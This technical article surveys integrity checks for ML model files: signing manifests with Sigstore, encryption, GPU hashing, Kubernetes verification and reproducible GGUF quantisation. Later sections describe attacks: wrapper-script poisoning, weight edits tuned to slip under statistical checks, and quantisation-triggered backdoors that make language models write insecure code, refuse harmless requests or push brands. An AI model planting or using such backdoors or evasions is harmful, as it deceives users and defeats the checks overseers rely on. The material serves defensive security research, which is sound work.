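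CoSAI recommends one signature over the whole manifest instead of one per file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. Each file would pass its own check, but the model would process its input incorrectly. Listing a hash for each file is still useful because a hub may offer the same weights in several formats, and a user who needs only one format can check just the files for that format.

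OpenSSF published the file format separately on 25 June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format works for models of any type and size and doesn't depend on one particular program. The original software is written in Python, and the published format lets programmers using other languages write tools that accept the same signatures.

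### Keys, certificates and Sigstore identities

A publisher can sign a model with a bare key, a certificate or a Sigstore identity. With a bare key, the publisher has to get the public key to every user in a trustworthy way. A certificate makes this easier because an authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation, and users only have to trust the authority. In both cases, the publisher must guard a private key for months or years, and anyone who steals it can sign altered models in the publisher's name.

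Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works for models. The developer, or the program that trains the model, first proves its identity through a login service such as Google's or GitHub's. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log. It also saves proof of the log entry with the model, so users can verify the signature long after the certificate expires.

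The user has to specify the signer's expected identity and the login service that should have confirmed it. For example, IBM's *signature verification* page tells users of its Granite models to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. Without this step, the check would show only that someone with an account signed the model.

Sigstore makes a stolen key nearly useless, but it doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen account. An intruder who can log in as the developer can obtain a new certificate and sign whatever they like. The log would record this, so a company can discover signatures it didn't make, but only if it monitors the log.

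In the SolarWinds attack, intruders slipped their code into the company's build process, and the company signed the result itself. CoSAI gives the attack as an example of what can happen when a signing key leaks, but short-lived keys would not have prevented it. The equivalent for models would be an intruder who alters the weights before the training program signs them.

The log can also be a drawback for a company with an unreleased model, since outsiders can see that someone there signed something and when. Version 1.1 of the software, released in October 2025, added support for private Sigstore services. It also lets publishers keep a long-lived key on a hardware device, such as a USB security key, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

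### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It calls itself the first major model hub to do so, and it marks signed models with a badge on the website. One example is a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match what Meta trained.

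The instructions for checking a model also have a weakness, because they tell users to download NVIDIA's public certificate from the same online service that provides the model and the signature. If an intruder took over that service and replaced all three, only users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project, said in an interview OpenSSF published in July 2026 that Kaggle, another large hub, had also adopted signing. Kaggle's upload tool signs each model automatically, and its servers verify the signature. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch, which most developers use to load models, will eventually check signatures by default, which would protect users who never think to check them.

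Version 1.0 of the software adopted a different format from the test format early adopters were using, so their signatures stopped working until version 1.0.1 restored support. That release also fixed a more serious error, in which the command-line tool could report success after a failed verification. An automated system that relied on that result would have loaded an altered model. The package index entry for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classifies the software as alpha, an early stage of development.

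Maruseac expects a second version of the format to combine a model's signature with other signed statements, such as its test scores or which model it was made from. One proposal puts each statement on its own line of a file, but he points out that somebody could then delete a line. An attacker could do this to hide an unfavourable test result, unless another signature covered the complete list.

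### Signing compared with encrypting the file

Companies that install models on cameras, factory machines and other devices often encrypt the file instead. In the guide for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural networks, the developer encrypts the model before sending it to the device, which stores only the encrypted copy. When the application starts, it decrypts the model into memory and passes it to OpenVINO. The toolkit doesn't provide encryption or authentication, so developers have to add them with other software.

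An OpenVINO blog post gives a worked example that encrypts a model with AES in CBC mode, and acknowledges that this protects the model only on disk. Even there, CBC hides the weights but doesn't reliably reveal edits to them. The post lists "ensuring inference integrity" among the problems developers face, but its example doesn't solve that problem.

The commands in OpenVINO's *Model Security* also use the same 16 characters, "openvino encrypt", as both the key *K* and the initialisation vector. An attacker who can edit the encrypted file and later read the decrypted result from memory could therefore recover the key. They would replace the first three blocks with C₁, a block of zeros, and C₁ again. The first block decrypts to D(C₁) ⊕ *K* and the third to D(C₁) ⊕ 0, so XORing the two results gives *K*. An attacker who can read memory could have taken the weights anyway, but with *K* they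 can also encrypt a model of their own for every device that shares the key. The post calls this a simple example, and the guide tells developers to follow good cryptographic practice, which would rule out this reuse, but developers often copy sample code.

| | Signed but not encrypted | Encrypted with AES-CBC | Encrypted with AES-GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the key | Anyone with the key |
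| Who can detect a change | Anyone with the public key | Nobody, reliably | Anyone with the key |
| Who can make an altered file that the device accepts | Anyone with the private key | Anyone who can edit the file | Anyone with the key |
| If the secret key leaks | Attackers can sign altered models | Attackers can read every copy | Attackers can read every copy and make altered ones |

A leaked signing key is easier to recover from than a leaked encryption key. The publisher can revoke the signing key, sign the models again with a new one, and tell users to reject the old signatures. But attackers who get an encryption key can decrypt the model and keep the copy, so the damage is permanent.

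An encryption key is also more likely to leak than a signing key, since every device needs it to run the model. The OpenVINO guide suggests using Intel's SGX to protect the key and tie it to one device. A signing key never has to leave the publisher, and the public key on the device can't be used to forge a signature. But someone who controls the device can still replace the public key or remove the signature check.

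An owner who needs both secrecy and integrity can sign the original files, put the signature in the folder with them, and encrypt everything with AES-GCM. The device checks the tag as it decrypts the folder, then verifies the signature before loading the weights. The signature stops a customer who has the decryption key from altering the model and passing it on as the owner's. Encrypting the signature also hides the file hashes it contains, which outsiders could otherwise compare with those of public models to see whether the secret model is a copy.

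Signing the encrypted files instead lets a hub or server check them without being able to decrypt them, but the publisher has to sign again whenever it encrypts the model with a different key. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, can already decrypt models inside a trusted execution environment, but that its developers haven't settled whether a signature should cover the encrypted or the decrypted files.

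### The cost of hashing

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign or verify a model. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL took 26 seconds with the slowest hash function they tried on an ordinary processor. Saving the same model to disk took 34 seconds.

Ordinary SHA-256 has to process a file in order because it combines each block of data *m*ᵢ with the result for everything before it, *h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ). The thousands of small cores in a graphics processor wouldn't speed this up, because only one could work at a time.

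Sentry, the system that Gan and Ghodsi built, uses a hash tree instead. It copies the weights to the GPU, divides them into 8,192-byte blocks, and hashes each block in a separate thread. The threads then hash the results in pairs, halving the number of hashes each round until one remains. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so this takes 21 rounds. Changing any weight changes the hash of its block, and therefore every hash above it in the tree.

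A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tested three ways to hash them. Copying the layers into one continuous block is simple but doubles the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately is slower, especially for a model with hundreds of layers, but it shows which layers have changed, which helps an owner confirm that fine-tuning altered only the intended ones. The fastest method leaves the layers in place, and each thread looks up where to read in a table. For GPT2-XL, this method needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory.

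On an A6000 card, this method hashed models 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. If the CPU's 26 seconds was also for SHA-3, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. The maximum speedup was lower with SHA-256, about 30 times on the A6000 and 52 times on an A100, because CPUs have special instructions that speed up SHA-256.

These comparisons overstate the GPU's advantage, because the baseline hashed the model sequentially even though its processor had 64 cores. Using a hash tree on all the cores would have narrowed the gap considerably. OpenSSF's software can already hash parts of a file in parallel, and version 1.1 added BLAKE3, a hash function with a built-in tree. A tree gives a different hash from ordinary SHA-256, so Sentry can't check a signature unless the publisher used the same method.

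Gan and Ghodsi also tested lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of the blocks instead of combining them in a tree. Their version ran up to 500 times as fast as the same method on a CPU. After changing one block, an owner can update the total by subtracting the old hash and adding the new one. But sums are easier to forge than trees, because an attacker who can make small changes to many blocks can search for a combination whose hashes add up to the original total. Sentry's total is 64 bytes long, which is probably too short to prevent this in a model with a million blocks.

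For models that arrive over a network, when the hash is computed can matter more than how fast. Kliukovkin measured this on a rented server, using files the size of models with one, seven and 70 billion 16-bit weights.

| | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Download and hash at the same time | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download first, then hash | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

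Hashing the two larger files while they downloaded added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing the largest file afterwards added 53%, or almost 20 minutes, mostly because the server had to read the file back from disk. The 14-gigabyte file still fitted in the server's memory, and hashing it took about 13 seconds, or roughly a gigabyte per second. At that speed, 140 gigabytes would take a little over two minutes.

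The result depends on the test's slow disk, which could handle only about 130 megabytes per second. On a server that loads several gigabytes per second, a single core could not hash the data as fast as it arrived, so parallel hashing like Sentry's would save noticeable time.

### Making servers check

A signature protects a server only if something checks it before the model runs. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes users can require signatures on the programs, but that check happens before a helper program downloads the weights from a storage service, and nothing then checks the weights against a signature.

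Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early proof of concept for an add-on that fills part of this gap. Before an application starts, the add-on runs a small program to verify the model's signature, and if verification fails, the application doesn't start. The add-on checks only applications that have a certain label when Kubernetes creates them, so if an administrator forgets the label, the model runs unchecked.

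Kliukovkin has proposed building the signature check into KServe's download program, which handles every byte of a downloaded model. In strict mode, a model would not run if its signature was missing or wrong, or if the checking software crashed. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. Strict mode would also let such an attacker stop the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A milder mode would only issue warnings and would offer no real protection. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper came out in July 2026.

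Even a strict check would accept an old model, because its signature remains valid. An attacker who controls the storage could put back a version with a known flaw, much as a replay attack restores old data in memory, or substitute a different model signed by the same company. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to cover the model's name and, where possible, its version. An administrator can also specify the exact hash to accept, which rules out every other model, but must then update the hash for each new release.

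Caching can also let a server load a model without fully checking it. When KServe downloaded the 140-gigabyte model from a storage service, it took about 39 minutes to give its first answer. With the model packaged in the same format as a program, the first start took 76 minutes, but the server kept a copy, and later starts took 11.7 seconds. That is too short to hash 140 gigabytes on this machine, so the later starts can't have included a full check of the copy. Kliukovkin assumes that nobody has tampered with the server. An owner who is less sure of this would have to spend some of the time saved on checking the copy.

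### Dishonest signers and unsigned templates

PoisonGPT's makers could have signed it, and the signature would have been valid. CoSAI describes a signature as a claim by an identified party. Users decide whether to trust that party and can stop trusting it if the claim proves false. This works well for a known company with a reputation to lose, but less well for a hub with thousands of unfamiliar publishers. According to Maruseac, several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, and some belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to prove that a familiar name isn't enough.

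Files outside the signature can also change what users see. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies the scripts that many applications wrap around a language model. A wrapper script reads its settings from a configuration file, inserts the user's question into a template, sends it to the model, and formats the answer. Whoever writes the wrapper can alter any answer without changing the weights.

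In the attack, the wrapper contains a hidden marker and the configuration file contains two hashes. The wrapper computes a keyed hash of the marker and an ordinary hash of its own text. If both match the stored hashes, it changes the model's answer, for example by adding a banner. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged. Neither file looks suspicious alone, because the trigger depends on both.

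The five models in the main test showed the altered output in 91 to 100% of cases. When signatures covered the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and configuration file, the attack still succeeded in 75 to 82% of cases. It is not clear why partial signing reduced the success rate, since it doesn't cover the files the attack changes. Arif and colleagues attribute such variation to how each test displayed and filtered the output. Signing the wrapper and configuration file as well would block the attack, because changing either would invalidate the signature.

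A practical weakness of the attack is that its keyed hash needs a secret key on the victim's machine, and an attacker who can only publish files has no obvious way to put it there. A simpler trigger would not need the key but would be easier for an inspector to find. The tests also used harmless changes. In a separate test, adding a banner or a disclaimer always worked, but reordering a list of recommendations worked only 17% of the time because many answers contained no list.

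OpenSSF's format protects against this if the wrapper is in the signed folder, but many wrappers come from a code-sharing site, an example notebook or another outside source. Version 1.1 of the software also added an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. This helps when the folder contains temporary files, but it would let an attacker add a script or template without causing verification to fail. If the application loads such files automatically, it would run the signed weights with the attacker's instructions.

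### Changes after the check

A typical verification program hashes the model files on disk, and a different program later reads them and copies the weights to the GPU. Anyone who can replace a file between the two steps can get altered weights past the check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) identify it as a weakness of checking models on the CPU and running them on the GPU. They add that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the CPU can take several minutes, which leaves plenty of time to replace a file.

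KServe would have a similar gap under Kliukovkin's proposal. After the check, the model would be stored in a folder where another program in the same application could change it. If the model server alone crashed and restarted, it would read the folder again without a new check. KServe gives the model server read-only access, but the proposal relies on the administrator to keep untrusted programs out of the application.

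One way to close the gap is to read each file into memory once, then hash and load that same copy. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU, so it can also detect changes made on the way there. They still assume that the user's machine is secure. An attacker who controls it could make the software report a match regardless of the hash. Spoczynski and Melara want to run the check inside a confidential virtual machine that extends to the GPU, but they list the tamper-proof version as a future capability that depends on new Intel hardware.

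After Sentry finishes a check, a bit flip in GPU memory goes unnoticed until the next check. Gan and Ghodsi ran their main tests on an A6000, the type of card on which *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor* caused such flips. If a full check of GPT2-XL really takes a tenth of a second, an owner could repeat it every minute and lose less than 0.2% of the GPU's time, but a model with altered weights could still answer questions for up to a minute. Run-time checksums such as RADAR's can shorten that delay by checking the weights each time the processor loads them.

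Repeated checks also require the weights in memory to match the ones the publisher signed. The weights no longer match if the owner has fine-tuned the model or converted it to a smaller format.

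## Quantised copies of signed models

People who run a language model on their own computer usually download a quantised copy rather than the files its developer signed. The copy typically has 2 to 8 bits per weight and is in GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, and by Ollama, which builds on it. Registry operators and volunteers produce these copies, as Patodiya (2026) explains in *Broken on Arrival*.

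Quantising a model changes its weights, so the developer's signature can't verify the copy. Whoever quantised the model can sign the copy, but that shows only who made it, not whether they made other changes to the weights during the conversion. Checking for such changes requires repeating the conversion from the original and comparing the two files, which works best if the same conversion always produces the same bytes.

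### Why honest copies differ

The most widely used GGUF formats, called k-quants, divide weights into blocks of 16 or 32. The converter stores each weight *x*ᵢ as a small whole number *q*ᵢ, which stands for *s*·*q*ᵢ + *m*, where each block has its own scale *s* and sometimes an offset *m*. According to Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, the converter tries slightly different scales for each block, rounds the weights with each one, and looks for the smallest total error, for example

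Σ *a*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − (*s*·*q*ᵢ + *m*))²

Here *a*ᵢ is the importance of weight *i*. The converter can estimate it from the weight's size or take it from an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text.

The result of this search can depend on how a compiler translated the converter's code. Many processors can multiply and add in one step, rounding once instead of twice. Programmers call this floating-point contraction. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. In two steps, it rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting and gets 0, whereas in one step it gets 0.0001.

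Such a small difference matters when two scales are almost equally good. Two builds of the converter that follow the same rule might then choose different scales, such as 0.1 and 0.0996, and so store different bytes. A weight of 0.349 is 3.49 steps at the first scale, which rounds to 3, and 3.504 steps at the second, which rounds to 4.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted a model with 1.5 billion weights to four quantised formats on an Apple computer with an Arm chip and on a Linux machine with an x86 chip. Each machine produced the same file every time, but the files differed between machines for every format except Q8_0, which involves no search for scales. Turning off floating-point contraction made the files identical across machines in all four formats and changed the 4-bit model's perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error.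 A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### The 200 most-downloaded repositories

Liu and Tsai also examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate its file exactly.

GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor type or contraction setting, so no file could have passed on its own. The researchers therefore searched the model cards, which describe each model. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave those three details. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198.

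The result of zero measures only record-keeping. A checker may still be able to recreate the files by guessing the missing settings and seeing whether the output matches. Liu and Tsai tried this with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. All four belong to one volunteer, who discloses more than most: the 16-bit weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release.

| Model and file | Tensors in the file | Matched using the model card, x86 | Matched with the exact recipe, x86 |
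|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The model cards alone were enough to reproduce only one of the eight files. A label such as "Q4_K_M" means a standard mixture of precisions, but the volunteer had kept some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at higher precision. The full list is in the header of each finished file. With that list and contraction turned off, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, where the standard build leaves contraction off anyway.

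Five files matched on the Arm machine, which needed the changed setting. Two of the others differed in a single tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two processors store as different codes with the same value. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file matched on neither machine. It came from an older software release that adapts its code to the processor it is compiled on, and none of six builds reproduced it.

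Liu and Tsai also recalculated an importance matrix from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. A converter therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just name the sample text.

These matches also begin with the volunteer's own 16-bit file rather than the developer's weights, so the check would miss any alteration made before that point. For one other model, Liu and Tsai ruled out such an alteration by recreating the 16-bit file exactly from the developer's release.

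### Tampering that looks like rounding

A checker who can't reproduce the converter's build has to judge whether the differences between two files look like the result of a different build or of tampering. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, changing the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the 4-bit file's weights, typically by 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a stored 4-bit code by one has a much larger effect, typically 27% of that standard deviation.

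The checker could therefore count the weights that moved by more than 10% of the standard deviation. Across five pairs of honest builds, this count reached 0.19% of the weights, so the alarm threshold must be at least that high. With the threshold at 0.19%, the check caught every tampered copy in which at least 0.2% of the codes, at random positions, had moved by one step. Tampering that changes up to about two million of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights can still pass. A checker who has to allow for more kinds of build must tolerate even more changes.

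An attacker can target blocks with a small scale rather than choose positions at random. In these blocks, changing a quantised value by one step barely changes the weight. Liu and Tsai hid changes to 0.43% of the weights this way, although such small changes give the attacker less influence over the model.

A targeted edit did better with far fewer changes. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final internal state *h* and that token's row *E* in a table, Σ *h*ᵢ*E*ᵢ. An attacker who wants a certain token can raise *E*ᵢ slightly wherever *h*ᵢ is positive and lower it slightly wherever *h*ᵢ is negative. Each edit increases the token's score, so many tiny edits can add up to a large increase.

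Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by editing one row, keeping every edit below the 10% limit. The method worked on two of three prompts. Neither counting the larger changes nor looking for the largest one revealed the edits. Liu and Tsai tested single prompts, not a full backdoor, but the results show that a tampered copy can pass the statistical test.

### A signed list of inputs

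Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of everything that went into the conversion:

- a hash of the original weights
- the precision of each tensor
- the exact importance matrix
- the llama.cpp release and build settings
- the tokenizer, chat template and other parts of the file.

Other people then rerun the conversion and record in a public log whether their hash matches, so users can check the log instead of converting the model themselves. If all honest builds agree, a single honest rebuilder can expose any alteration. Debian, a free operating system, already applies this idea to ordinary software, and its testers can rebuild, bit for bit, more than 96% of its packages for one common processor type.

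Checking a random sample would take less computation, but it is poor at detecting small edits. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* superblocks (groups of 256 weights) and the checker tests *k* of them, the chance of finding an alteration is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If 100 are altered, the checker would have to test about 810,000 for a 95% chance of detection. If only one is altered, it would have to test 95% of them for the same chance.

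*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force standards body, proposes a different signed record. It contains hashes of the original model, the quantised copy and the conversion program, along with the rounding error in each layer. It omits the calibration data and build settings, so outsiders may be unable to rerun the conversion. They would instead reject copies with unusually large errors, but small targeted edits can evade this test.

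### Faithful copies of bad originals

Even an exact match doesn't mean the copy works. Patodiya tested 305 model versions in Ollama's official library and found seven that solved at most six of 164 programming problems. She rebuilt five of them from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so the files were undamaged. They had been made without an importance matrix. With one, three of the four failing versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no problems to solving between 76 and 113. The missing matrix doesn't fully explain the failures, because a smaller model from the same family worked without one.

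An attacker can also prepare an original that misbehaves only after an honest conversion. Rounding makes this possible because many originals produce the same copy. With a scale of 0.1, for example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack. The attacker trains a model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well while keeping the weights within those limits, so quantising it brings the bad behaviour back.

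The limits are hard to calculate for K-quants because each block's scale depends on all the weights in the block. Egashira and colleagues therefore fixed the weights that matter most to the scale and let the others move only towards their rounded values. This preserved enough of the stored codes, though not all of them. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B in a common 4-bit format.

| Behaviour | Ordinary model | Prepared original | Prepared model after quantising |
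|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

The prepared original wrote safer code than the ordinary model, which could attract users. Its publisher could sign it, an honest volunteer could quantise it, and anyone who repeated the conversion would get a matching hash. Sharif lists this attack among the threats that the draft addresses, but checking for large rounding errors would probably miss it, because moving weights towards their rounded values makes the errors smaller.

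The attacker must control the original model, so the attack threatens users of unfamiliar publishers more than users of a trusted developer. Testing the original doesn't reveal the attack, so users have to test the copy they will run. One translation model from Dardini and colleagues never confused friendly and hostile forces in tests at 16 bits, but its quantised version swapped them in up to 85% of cases.

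Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising can disable the attack. Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount differs between models, and that too much makes the model worse. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) instead adds a small correction to the output of each quantised layer, calculated from harmless sample text. On Qwen2.5-3B, three versions of the attack had jailbreak success rates of 82 to 88%. A compact form of the correction reduced this to at most 5.3% and used about 3.2% more memory.

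Adding noise changes the stored bytes, so a copy with noise would fail the comparison unless the signed list included the exact noise. The correction from Seo and colleagues is stored alongside the quantised weights and leaves them unchanged, so anyone who rebuilds those weights could still check the copy.

### Conversions of secret weights

Anyone who wants to check a quantised copy by rebuilding it needs the original weights, which encryption withholds. With the CryptoTensors format from Zhu and colleagues, a developer can put an encrypted model on a public hub and give the key only to authorised users. People without the key can't convert the model, so fewer people can make a tampered copy. But an authorised user can still decrypt the weights, alter them during conversion and pass on the result, and the public can't compare it with the original.

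The format leaves its header readable, so outsiders can see each tensor's name, shape and number format. They could use this to check part of the quantisation recipe, but none of the values. The authentication tags can't rule out changes made before encryption, because whoever encrypts an altered copy also computes tags that match it.

A developer can avoid relying on volunteers by making and signing the quantised copies itself, so that the signature covers the file people run. IBM's *gguf* repository, for instance, automates the conversion and testing of its Granite models. Granite's original weights are public, so outsiders could try to repeat the conversion. Customers of a secret model would have to trust either the developer or an auditor who was given the decryption key to rerun the conversion and sign the result.

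Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret data behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a setting in which a provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) applies such proofs to quantised models. The proof covers how the answer was calculated but not how the model was quantised, so a provider could commit to a tampered copy and still produce valid proofs. Attested hardware could provide evidence about the quantisation by reporting which program ran on which secret weights, if users trust the hardware and the program.
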